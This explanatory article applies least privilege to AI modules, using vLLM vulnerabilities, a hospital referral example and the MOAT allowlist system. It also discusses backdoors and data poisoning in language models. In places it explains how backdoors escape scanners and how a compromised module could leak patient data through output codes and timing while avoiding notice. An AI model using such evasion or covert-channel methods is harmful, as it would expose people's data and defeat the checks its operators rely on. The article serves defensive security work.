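# Least privilege for AI modules: how restricting a model's inputs, hardware and outputs limits the damage if it is compromised

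## The principle of least privilege and the parts of an AI module

The principle of least privilege is the computer security rule that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. A backup program needs to read files and write copies of them, but it does not need to install software, so a careful administrator withholds that permission. The rule also applies to software that contains an AI model. A module is a part of a software system with its own job and boundary, and an AI module is usually a model together with the software that runs it. A privilege is permission to do one thing, such as read a file, open a network connection or use a device. A module's grant is the full set of its privileges.

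The standard wording of the principle of least privilege dates from 1975, when many users shared one large computer. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their paper opens with the example of an airline's booking system. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for people the agent can name. A boarding agent can also print the list of passengers on a flight. The airline might deny that list to reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

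They gave three reasons for the rule. The main one is that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes them less likely to use a privilege by mistake or improperly. Finally, when someone suspects misuse, there are fewer programs to audit, since only those that hold the privilege could be responsible. The limit on damage also applies to attacks, because an intruder who takes over a program gets that program's privileges.

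The principle of least privilege needs a separate mechanism to enforce it. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that if some mechanism can provide "firewalls", the principle gives the rationale for where to install them. In the simplest machine they describe, this mechanism is a hardware register holding two numbers: the lowest memory address a program may use, and how many locations beyond that address it may reach. Circuitry checks every memory reference against these numbers, and only a supervisor program can change them. A present-day counterpart is a sandbox, an enforced boundary that stops a program from using anything outside its grant. Writing down a strict grant restricts nothing if the module runs without a sandbox, and even a sound sandbox doesn't protect files that an administrator leaves readable inside it.

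### The parts of a module

Deciding what an AI module needs starts with identifying its parts. The weights are the numbers that training produced. They are stored on disk as a large file and do nothing on their own. The model code defines the calculation that uses the weights, including the layers, their order and any custom processing. The serving software loads the model, feeds it inputs and returns its outputs. Popular examples are vLLM, built for data centres, and llama.cpp, which also runs on personal computers. The remaining parts are the inputs, the outputs and the hardware, which usually includes an accelerator such as a graphics processor (GPU).

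A model download often contains both weights, which are data, and model code, which is a program. People tend to call both "the model", but the difference matters for security. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) covers five platforms where a model can come with custom code that runs on the user's machine when the model loads. Hugging Face is the best known of them. In vLLM, the trust_remote_code setting is supposed to let the operator control whether such code runs. According to *CVE-2026-22807* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, vLLM versions from 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.14.0 loaded some of this code without checking the setting. Anyone who could tamper with the model's repository could run programs on the server during startup, before it handled any requests.

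The serving software is by far the most complicated of the conventional parts. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes its usual construction. At startup, an initializer reads the configuration, a loader places the weights on the chosen hardware, and the program opens a network port. A parser then checks and formats each request, and a job manager keeps it separate from others in progress. An input processor splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model operates on. The model generates new tokens one at a time, each depending on those before it, and an output processor turns them back into text and sends the reply. Meanwhile, a resource manager handles memory, including a cache of intermediate results that the model reuses instead of recomputing, and a backend adapter handles calls to the hardware. Most of these steps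 are ordinary programming with no learned behaviour, and they fail in the same ways as other programs.

### Training, loading and inference

A model goes through three phases: training, loading and inference. Training adjusts the weights to fit a body of data. Loading reads the finished model from storage and rebuilds it in memory. Inference computes outputs from inputs without changing the weights. An inference-only model is a trained model used only for this last phase. Its weights are fixed, and it has no tools, no memory and no way to learn. It therefore doesn't need the data set or the permission to change weights that training requires.

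Such a model is unusually easy to restrict because the way it uses the computer hardly varies. With most software, it is hard to say in advance which actions are proper, since one text editor may need a folder that another never touches. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) argue that running a model is more uniform, because the framework that executes the model largely determines how it interacts with the operating system, and the same framework behaves similarly from one model to the next. One short list of permitted actions can therefore work for many models.

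Least privilege is harder to apply to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) traces the difficulty to the language model, which "represents all possible programs at once", so nobody can say beforehand what access it will need. An inference-only model is just as versatile, and will translate a poem or correct a proof on request, but whatever the prompt, its hardware only takes in numbers, multiplies them and outputs numbers. The module's owner can therefore set its permissions once. An agent also accesses files and makes web requests, and which ones it needs depends on the task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which makes least privilege its first principle for autonomous agents, accordingly asks for permissions that change with the task, and for explicit authorisation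 whenever they expand.

A module with few privileges can still have a large effect on the world. Its authority is everything it can cause, directly or by influencing other parts of the system. For example, a model that can only return a score between 0 and 1 has a great deal of authority if another program approves loans based on that score.

### How a module goes wrong

A compromised module is one that behaves against its owner's wishes because of a flaw, an intrusion or a backdoor.

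A flaw is a mistake with no attacker behind it, and it can lie in the infrastructure rather than the weights. For example, in August 2025 Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of the servers that run its Claude models. A few people who asked questions in English then got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces this to a performance optimization that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear.

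An intrusion is an attacker's takeover of the software around the model. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes an attack on vLLM that begins with a malformed image. The image library raises an error, and vLLM sends back an error message containing a memory address. Operating systems randomize the location of a program's memory to keep attackers from predicting addresses, but the leaked address reduces the number of guesses needed from four billion to about eight. A second bug, in a decoder for JPEG 2000 images, then lets the attacker run code on the server. Gund and Maniath (2026), in *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, report that attackers exploited LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to models, and that attacks on exposed AI systems included credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. Malicious code in a downloaded model also counts as an intrusion, because it gives the attacker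 control of the running program.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the usual method in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The attacker adds a pattern to some of the training examples, then adds the same pattern to an input they want the model to get wrong. A spam filter with a backdoor might do well in every test and still let through any message that contains a certain odd phrase.

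An intruder in the serving software can use every permission granted to the program, so they can read any file or open any connection that it could. A backdoor in the weights can only change the outputs, and the harm depends on what people and programs do with them. A flaw can be in either the software or the weights. The literature tends to treat the two separately, and NIST's taxonomy covers attacks on the model but not accidental flaws or conventional attacks on the platform. Whoever sets a module's permissions must account for all three.

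Saltzer and Schroeder sorted the harm into three kinds. In unauthorized release, someone reads information they should not have. In unauthorized modification, someone changes stored information, perhaps without being able to read it. In unauthorized denial of use, someone keeps legitimate users from their information, for example by crashing the system or firing a bullet into the computer. "Unauthorized" means contrary to the wishes of whoever controls the information, and the person responsible may be an otherwise legitimate user. NIST divides harm in the same way but calls the categories privacy compromise, integrity violation and availability breakdown. Its integrity category is wider than Saltzer and Schroeder's, since it includes an attacker causing a model to make a wrong prediction, even if no stored record has changed.

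### Four companion principles

Least privilege is one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. The principles were meant to make flaws fewer and less serious. Nobody had a method for building secure systems, and penetration exercises on many general-purpose computers had all succeeded. The paper describes the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable. Four of the other principles determine whether limits on a component's privileges hold in practice.

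Fail-safe defaults means that the system refuses everything except what someone has expressly allowed. The usual tool is an allowlist, a list of permitted actions. Mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice than mistakes in a list of prohibitions, because a program stops and somebody complains when a file it needs is missing from the allowlist, whereas everything still works when a dangerous file is missing from the prohibitions. Before version 0.22.0, vLLM had a security check that failed silently. The programmers had written it as an "assert", a statement that Python skips in optimized mode. In that mode loading went ahead without the check, and NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) records that an attacker could run code on the server by publishing a malicious model on Hugging Face.

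Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This is difficult in a program with many routes to the same object. After the repair to trust_remote_code, two vLLM files, for the NemotronVL and Kimi K2.5 models, still had the permission to run outside code permanently switched on. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944* notes that this overrode an operator's explicit refusal, and Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* classes it as an incomplete fix of the earlier holes, because these files lay on separate code paths. Many operators seem to run no check at all. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. Mysterium sells network privacy, and some of those endpoints may be public on purpose or protected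 in another way.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Saltzer and Schroeder thought this mattered most for protection mechanisms, because normal use almost never reveals errors that let someone in improperly. Finding them takes line-by-line inspection, which nobody can do for a very large program. Software that serves AI models is large. Liu and colleagues sorted the root causes of 929 bugs in five serving programs into 28 categories. About 65% of the bugs showed up as crashes, and the study did not count security holes. Still, software that breaks in so many ways is a poor place for the barrier meant to contain it, which is a good reason to enforce a module's permissions from outside that software.

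The last of the four principles, least common mechanism, is to minimize whatever several users share and all depend on, since every shared part is a possible path from one user to another. The paper singles out shared variables. Liu and colleagues cite a case in llama.cpp in which workers handling different jobs shared a variable used to choose the next token, and their states conflicted. Sharing also means that one failure can cut off many users. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-54234* describes a specially crafted set of requests that crashes a vLLM worker and cuts off every client until someone restarts it. Operators still have a strong motive to share, because a separate copy of a large model for each user would take far more hardware.

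### Papernot's mapping to machine learning

These examples all concern the conventional software around a model. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applies each of the 1975 principles to the learning and the predictions themselves. For least privilege, it makes two proposals. The server that runs a model need not be able to read the data. With homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, only the user who sent the input could read it or the prediction. A system could also lose access to its training data once training has finished.

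Papernot interpreted fail-safe defaults as a rule that the system should withhold low-confidence predictions. He conceded that attackers would probably adapt to the threshold, and that they can often raise a network's confidence by altering the input. The rule makes an attack harder but does not prevent it. It also differs from the original principle, in which access depends on a permission somebody has granted, not on a score the attacker can influence. Complete mediation carried over more directly, as control over who may query the model and checks on where its data came from, although Papernot noted that many services, including search engines, barely authenticate their users.

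Papernot argued that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it, and left applying least privilege across the whole system to traditional computer security. Researchers returned to that work when language models began to act as agents. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) proposes that an agent give up any extra right as soon as it completes the action that required it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) sorts known attacks by the principles they violated. It classes exposed network ports and leaked secrets in Devin, a coding agent, as violations of least privilege, and an account takeover at DeepSeek as a violation of complete mediation. *No More, No Less* (2026) applies least privilege inside the model, using a privilege setting to change which internal computations the model can reach.

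## Why a smaller grant means a smaller worst case

In this invented example, a hospital uses a language model to sort 5,000 referral letters a day. The model reads each letter and returns one of 16 department codes, and a separate program forwards the letter to that department. The model needs to read the current letter and return a code. It doesn't need the patient database, a network connection or permission to write files.

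A module's grant allows a set of behaviours, including some that nobody would ever want. The worst case is the behaviour in that set that would do the hospital the most damage. As long as the sandbox holds, the module can't do anything outside the set, so the damage can't exceed the worst case. Withholding one of those extra privileges removes some behaviours from the set and adds none, so the new worst case can't be more damaging than the old one. In symbols, let B(G) be the set of behaviours that a grant G allows, and let D(b) be the damage from behaviour b. If B(G′) is contained in B(G), then the maximum of D over B(G′) is at most the maximum of D over B(G).

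The hospital can work out the bound without knowing why the module misbehaves, because a damaged weights file, an intruder and a backdoor all produce behaviours from the same list. This avoids a difficulty that Saltzer and Schroeder described. Preventing all unauthorized use is a negative requirement, and proving that a system meets it means showing that the designers anticipated every possible threat. The owner can work instead from the list of the module's privileges, which the owner wrote and which is far shorter than a list of threats.

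Removing a privilege lowers the worst case only if the worst case depends on that privilege. For example, cutting off the network does not stop the module from sending every letter to the wrong department. The argument also does not show how likely the worst case is, and it fails if the sandbox fails or the list is incomplete.

### The limits of backdoor detection

Backdoors are the hardest problem for an owner who would rather inspect a module and trust it once it passes. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, such as altering the last digits of the amount requested.

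Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer when it finds one. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. Someone who inspects the weights might still find the signature check. But they also proved that, for some simple models whose first layer consists of random numbers, a trainer can hide a backdoor from inspection by rigging only those numbers and otherwise following the standard algorithm on the client's own data. No efficient test can then tell the result from a clean model, even with access to the weights and the training data. Both proofs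 assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice, as most modern cryptography does. They concluded that with a classifier from an untrusted trainer, "the risks associated with a potential planted backdoor must be assumed", and they called for defences that don't depend on finding the backdoor.

An attacker may not need to train the model, only to get poisoned documents into its training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, describes 72 language models trained from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models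 of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents.

This shows that planting a simple backdoor takes little access. But gibberish is a mild harm, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

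*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more hopeful theoretical result for defenders. An attacker who poisons training data supplies examples with and without the trigger, and relies on the model to learn the rule that separates them. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it by poisoning either.

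Kaneko tested this on four language models using sequences of 16 numbers. In one version, the backdoor was supposed to fire when the number in a single secret position was large. The attacker's models told triggers from non-triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions did so with 85–93% accuracy. In the other version, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both the attacker's models and the defender's reconstructions did no better than guessing.

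The result doesn't overturn Goldwasser's because it covers only attackers who work through the labels of poisoned data, while Goldwasser's trainer edits the model or its random numbers directly. Anyone who publishes a model for download can do the same. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Kaneko's defender also needs the weights and a representative set of labelled triggers, which an owner who only suspects a backdoor is unlikely to have.

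Practical scanners try to find the trigger without such a set. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Microsoft that exploits models' tendency to memorize their poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message and collects what the model writes under 510 sampling settings. It then picks out recurring text fragments and measures how each one affects the model's attention and choice of words. Finally, it checks whether adding any of the ten most suspicious fragments to ordinary questions drastically changes the answers. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered.

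Those backdoors all had a fixed trigger phrase. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) tried the same scanner on 18 models whose poisoned behaviour depended on the task instead, such as inserting a chosen name whenever someone asked for a short verse. The scanner flagged none of them. Their own method compares a fine-tuned model with the model it started from, looking for tasks on which the two differ and for phrases that only the fine-tuned one keeps repeating. It identified the poisoned task in 56 of 108 Llama models and 61 of 108 Qwen models, and wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models. Many of the misses were weak attacks that seldom produced the planted content. But the method searches only a prepared list of tasks, and when the researchers removed the poisoned task from it, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean.

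Other recent results are similarly mixed. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of the Microsoft scanner's premise on a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows the bad behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. Their tools succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a test of a model's weights that flagged every backdoor tried. It also flagged two of six clean models, which had trained at a lower learning rate, until a rescaling step removed those false alarms. The threshold for one model family still rests on a single clean model.

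Scanning is worth doing because it can catch a bad model before anyone uses it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the company's scanner as one part of a broader defence rather than a "silver bullet". A clean scan is evidence only about the kinds of backdoor the scanner can find, and it doesn't protect against someone who breaks into the serving software a month later. The limit of 16 department codes still applies if the scanner misses a backdoor or someone breaks in.

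### Permission and authority

To find the worst case, the hospital has to look beyond the module's permissions to its authority, which includes whatever it can cause through other programs. The computer scientist Mark Miller drew this distinction in his dissertation, *Robust Composition*. Blockchain Commons' *Least Necessary* quotes him as saying it is unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder's principle means "least permission" or "least authority", and that the difference is enormous.

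Authority is harder to measure than permission because it depends on how the other programs behave. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (2016), by Drossopoulou, Noble, Miller and colleagues, proposes formal definitions of several bounds. These differ in whether they cover what a component can do now or what it may eventually become able to do, and in whether they consider only which components are connected or also how those components behave. The second difference matters for the hospital's forwarding program. If the hospital knows only that the module is connected to a program with access to patient records, it must assume that the module could affect those records. It can rule that out if it has also checked that the program accepts only the 16 codes and uses them only to choose a department.

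A program that uses its own permissions on someone else's behalf can be tricked into misusing them, which makes it a "confused deputy". The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

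The customer never had permission to write to the billing file, and the compiler worked as designed. Adding a check to the compiler would have been awkward, since whoever wrote that code could not have known which directories would later need protection. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as unforgeable tickets that prove their holder may use a particular object. With capabilities, the customer would have to hand over a ticket for the output file, not just its name. A customer with no ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

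The hospital could easily create its own confused deputy if, to help with debugging, it let the module return a file name along with each code and had the forwarding program save a log under that name. If the forwarding program can write to patient records, a compromised module could overwrite one by returning that record's file name, even though the module has no permission to write anything. Restricting the reply to one of 16 codes prevents this because the module can't return a file name.

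The module can also be the deputy, tricked into using its permissions for someone who lacks them. If it can search the patient database, someone could send in a letter containing instructions to look up a neighbour's test results, and the module might follow them. If it can see only the letter it is processing, the sender has no such permission to exploit. This is a reason to remove unused privileges even from a module that nobody has tampered with.

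### Lampson's confinement problem

Least privilege doesn't stop a module from misusing the data it does need. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the customer grants access only to what the program needs as input or output, the program can still harm the customer by doing the job badly or leaking the data to the program's owner. Bad work leaves incorrect outputs as evidence, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

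Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data. It could remember the data until its owner next called it, write it to a file or send a message. It could hide information in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could repeatedly open and close a file while another program checked whether the file was in use and read the pattern as ones and zeros. Or it could alternate between heavy and light computation while another program measured the machine's speed. He called paths like the last one "covert channels" because they were not designed to carry information. The bill was a "legitimate channel", since its purpose is to tell the owner something. The hospital's department codes are also a legitimate channel, and the timing of the replies is a covert one.

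Lampson first required a confined program to keep no memory from one call to the next. Forbidding it to call any other program would then be enough to confine it, but he considered that impractical because even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He suggested instead letting it call trusted programs and confining any untrusted program it calls.

Lampson proposed that the customer decide in advance everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, for instance by slowing the program down so that its running time revealed nothing. He expected that to be expensive. A customer willing to accept some leakage could instead limit how much information the channels can carry. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would leak only "a few bits or tens of bits".

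### How much the hospital module can leak

The same kind of estimate works for the hospital. A reply with N possible values carries at most log₂(N) bits. With 16 department codes, that is log₂(16) = 4 bits per letter. At 5,000 letters a day, the daily maximum is 20,000 bits, or 2,500 bytes, roughly the length of a one-page letter.

Suppose the module instead wrote a 500-token reply to each letter, using a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Each token could carry log₂(100,000), or about 16.6 bits, so each reply could carry about 8,300 bits, or 1 kB. The daily total would be about 5.2 MB. If the average letter is 3 kB long, the day's letters add up to 15 MB. Good compression can shrink English text to about a quarter of its size, so the replies could contain every letter in full. An open network connection running at 100 megabits per second could carry about a terabyte a day.

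| What the module can send | Maximum per letter | Maximum per day |
|---|---|---|
| One of 16 codes | 4 bits | 2,500 bytes |
| One of 16 codes, or no reply | 4.09 bits | 2,555 bytes |
| One of 16 codes, after one of 8 distinguishable delays | 7 bits | 4,375 bytes |
| A 500-token reply | about 1 kB | about 5.2 MB |
| Anything, over a 100-megabit connection | no fixed limit | about 1 TB |

As the table shows, limiting the codes doesn't limit everything an observer might learn. Silence acts as a seventeenth code, which adds very little information. Timing can add much more. If an observer can distinguish eight delays, each reply carries three extra bits. With 1,024 distinguishable delays, the timing would carry ten bits, more than twice as much as the code itself. The hospital could remove most of this channel by releasing replies on a fixed schedule, though every letter would then have to wait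 as long as the slowest one. Another program on the same machine might still pick up signals from the module's use of the processor, as in Lampson's example.

Even 2,500 bytes a day is enough for a compromised module to leak about 550 ten-digit patient numbers, since each number takes nine codes. The module would need memory to carry part of a number over from one letter to the next. An intruder in the serving software could provide that memory, but a backdoor in the weights of an inference-only model couldn't, as long as the serving software keeps each letter separate. The backdoor could then reveal at most four bits about each letter through the code, which is still enough to reveal whether a patient has a particular disease.

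A module that leaks data this way also has to misroute letters. If every code carried stolen data, the codes would be right only by chance, and about 15 letters in 16 would go to the wrong department. The hospital would notice within hours. A more careful attacker might misroute only 1% of the letters, or 50 a day, and encode the data in the choice of letters and the wrong code given to each. With 15 wrong codes to choose from, that allows at most log₂(C(5000, 50)) + 50 × log₂(15), or about 595 bits, where C(5000, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 letters from 5,000. Avoiding notice would therefore cut the leak from 2,500 bytes a day to about 75. The attacker would also need some way to see the codes and to know what the right ones were.

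None of these limits protects the patients from the module's mistakes. The module can still send every letter to the wrong department, or stop answering. Less obviously, it could send only suspected cancers to a department with a long waiting list. Its grant allows all of this, because choosing the department is its job. A smaller grant won't remove this harm, but the hospital can reduce it by checking and limiting [what the codes trigger](#).

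### Expected loss

A short formula shows what a barrier is worth when it sometimes fails. Let p be the chance that the module becomes compromised during a year, and q the chance that the barrier then fails. Let D_in be the damage a compromised module does while it stays inside its grant, and D_out the total damage if it gets out. The expected loss for the year is

p[(1 − q)D_in + qD_out].

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that p is 0.01, q is 0.05, D_in is $50,000 and D_out is $10 million. With no barrier, a compromised module can do the full $10 million of damage, so the expected loss is 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000. With the barrier, it is 0.01 × (0.95 × $50,000 + 0.05 × $10 million) = $5,475. The barrier removes almost 95% of the expected loss, and about 91% of what remains comes from cases where the barrier fails.

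That split affects what the hospital should spend money on next. Halving D_in, perhaps by catching misrouted letters sooner, would lower the expected loss by only $238. Making the barrier fail half as often would lower it by $2,488. Halving p through better scanning would lower it by $2,738, which is one reason to keep trying to detect backdoors. Damage inside the grant becomes the larger part of the expected loss only when q falls below D_in/(D_in + D_out), which is about 1 in 200 here.

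The value of q depends heavily on what caused the compromise, although the formula treats it as fixed. A faulty configuration that garbles the codes will almost never break out of a sandbox, while a skilled intruder will try to. Suppose that nine in ten compromises are accidents that never break the barrier, and the tenth is an intrusion that breaks it half the time. The average q is still 0.05 and the expected loss $5,475. If the chance of an intrusion then doubles from 0.001 to 0.002 a year, p rises by only a tenth, from 0.010 to 0.011, but the expected loss nearly doubles, to $10,500. An owner who had measured q mostly from accidents would badly underestimate this increase.

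Attackers can also try more than once. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* points out that if a language model used as the guard correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A conventional sandbox, by contrast, usually gives the same refusal when a blocked request is repeated. The main uncertainty is whether the sandbox has a usable hole. Once an attacker finds one, that attacker's chance of success is close to 1, and every hospital running the same sandbox is exposed at the same time.

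Finally, q depends on the grant. Each file, device or system call that a module may use also exposes code that an intruder can attack to try to escape. Removing one can therefore lower q as well as D_in, and with the figures above, the change in q would matter more. But q can rise if enforcing the restriction requires a complicated new program.

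## What a model needs in order to load and to run

Before the hospital can withdraw the privileges its module doesn't need, it has to find out which ones the module uses. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) notes that loading one model can generate thousands of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file. Most come from the framework, the library that carries out the model's calculations, and from other software it depends on, so nobody could list the necessary privileges from memory. A more practical approach is to run harmless models, record what they do and allow only those actions.

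Digregorio and colleagues argued that models run by the same framework behave alike, and built a system called MOAT to test this. MOAT keeps a short allowlist for each framework and reports anything a model does that isn't on it.

### From system calls to an allowlist

System calls alone make a poor allowlist because one call can serve several purposes. On Linux, mmap can reserve empty memory or give a program access to a file, depending on the details the program supplies, and clone can start a new thread within a program or a separate process. MOAT therefore translates each call into an action, such as reading a file, changing a file, using a device, opening a network connection or starting a program. Each action includes its target, so reading the model's own file and reading the computer's list of user accounts count as different actions, even though the program makes the same call for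 both.

MOAT has separate lists of permitted actions for loading and inference, since a model needs files while it loads that it may never need again. To draw up the lists, the researchers recorded the actions of 600 harmless models they had generated, 100 in each of six common categories. They added about 1,000 models from Hugging Face to exercise parts of the frameworks that the generated models might have missed. Recording alone would have permitted any dangerous action that a harmless model happened to take, so they then checked each new action by hand, assuming that the model file could be malicious. If an attacker could abuse a permission, the researchers narrowed it, for instance by replacing access to a whole folder with access to particular files.

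Frameworks delay parts of their setup until a program first needs them, which complicates the recording. If that happens while a model is answering its first question, the setup is recorded as part of inference. MOAT's controlling program therefore imports the libraries and prepares the devices beforehand. The researchers estimate that they had to trigger about 20 delayed setup steps this way. The program then sends a signal to start recording, calls the framework's loading or inference function, and sends another signal to stop.

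The researchers produced five lists: loading and inference for PyTorch, loading and inference for Keras, and inference for TensorFlow. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries, but many entries appear on several lists, so there are only 27 distinct entries. Checking an unfamiliar action took between ten minutes and three hours. They estimate that an analyst with at least three years' experience in machine learning and systems security could cover both loading and inference for a new framework in one or two working days.

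That is a small burden for a list that many models can share, provided the list doesn't need constant updates. The researchers used two versions each of Keras and PyTorch without changing it. Installing ten additional libraries required more setup steps but no new permissions. The researchers accept that a major change to a framework could still make harmless models break the rules until someone updates the list.

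### What the lists allow

The table summarizes four of the five lists. The C library is a set of basic routines that almost every Linux program uses, and uname is a small program that reports the name of the operating system.

| Action | PyTorch loading | Keras loading | Keras inference | TensorFlow inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Python installation, model folder | The same, plus the C library, library settings and memory information | Python installation, model folder, C library, library settings | The same as Keras inference, plus processor and memory settings |
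| Change files | PyTorch's temporary loading files | None | None | None |
| Run code from other files | None | uname, C library | uname, C library | uname, C library |
| Use devices | Text output only | Text output only | Text output only | Text output only |
| Use the network | No | No | No | No |
| Ask about the system | Time | Time and system information | System information | System information |

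All four lists also let the process change its own internal state. None lets it use the network, and the two inference lists don't let it change files. If the hospital enforced either inference list, a compromised module could not contact an attacker directly or overwrite a patient record.

Inference needs few system calls because the processor multiplies matrices by reading numbers from memory the process already holds and writing the results back to that memory. The process needs the operating system only to reach something outside, such as a file, or to obtain more memory. Digregorio and colleagues found that the delay MOAT added during inference depended little on the model's size, because matrix operations make no system calls. During loading, the delay grew roughly in proportion to the model's size, since a larger file takes more calls to read.

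Most of the entries are there because of how the framework is written. Multiplying matrices doesn't require the name of the operating system, and TensorFlow probably reads the processor's details only to choose suitable routines. An owner might be able to finish these steps during startup and then remove the entries, so even these short lists probably allow more than inference needs.

Some of what remains could still cause trouble. If the hospital keeps a password in the model folder, the module can read it. Servers also often save a module's text output in a log. A compromised module could print whole letters there, and anyone able to read the log would see them despite the limit of 16 department codes. The hospital should discard that output or treat the log as confidential.

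The measurements come from a laptop on which the frameworks used only the CPU. A module that uses a GPU needs permissions that aren't in the table, because it sends work to the GPU through a driver, which involves additional system calls. On the laptop, MOAT took between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds to set up and added up to 3.2 seconds while recording. That is acceptable for checking a file before use, but the researchers recommend a faster way of monitoring system calls for a live service. The version they tested only logged forbidden actions, whereas a sandbox would have to block them to limit damage.

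### How well the lists separate harmful models from harmless ones

The researchers tested MOAT on 31 exploits. Of these, 27 used security flaws in Keras or PyTorch, and four misused ordinary TensorFlow operations. The exploits tried to steal a file, reveal the computer's network address, plant code or gain remote access. MOAT detected all 31 using lists drawn up before the tests.

To imitate attacks that nobody had seen before, the researchers used old versions of the frameworks or switched off later protections. One flaw, in a Keras component that loads an outside model, was not public at the time. The imitation is reasonable because MOAT has no rules about particular flaws. But each exploit was written to achieve one of the same four aims, as far as its flaw allowed, and those aims require conspicuous actions such as sending data or changing a file. The test is therefore weaker evidence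 of how MOAT handles an attacker who tries to stay within the list.

A larger test shows that the lists rarely block harmless models. The researchers collected 88,789 model files from Hugging Face and excluded those that needed extra libraries, which left 77,974. MOAT flagged 23, or about one in 3,400. All 23 were malicious, with behaviour ranging from running operating-system commands to giving an attacker remote control. The test covered only loading, so it doesn't show that the inference lists suit as wide a range of models. The researchers also inspected only the flagged files, so they can't say how many malicious ones MOAT missed.

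A smaller comparison does measure how many malicious models MOAT misses, using the harmless and malicious models collected for *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). The comparison leaves out three malicious models that could work only on Windows and corrects one label. Of the remaining 334 models, 80 were malicious by the original standard. MOAT missed 21 of them, or 26.2%, and raised no false alarms.

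The researchers argued that those 21 models do no harm. Eighteen only print a message or do something similar. Of the other three, one contains a syntax error, one prepares code but never runs it, and one calls a missing script. With all 21 relabelled as harmless, MOAT had no misses and no false alarms.

Which standard is better depends on what the owner wants to know. If a file prints "hello" when someone opens it, its author can run code on the machine, and someone choosing a model to download would want a warning. An owner trying to limit damage can let the file print, because the list allows printing but would block the author from doing something worse.

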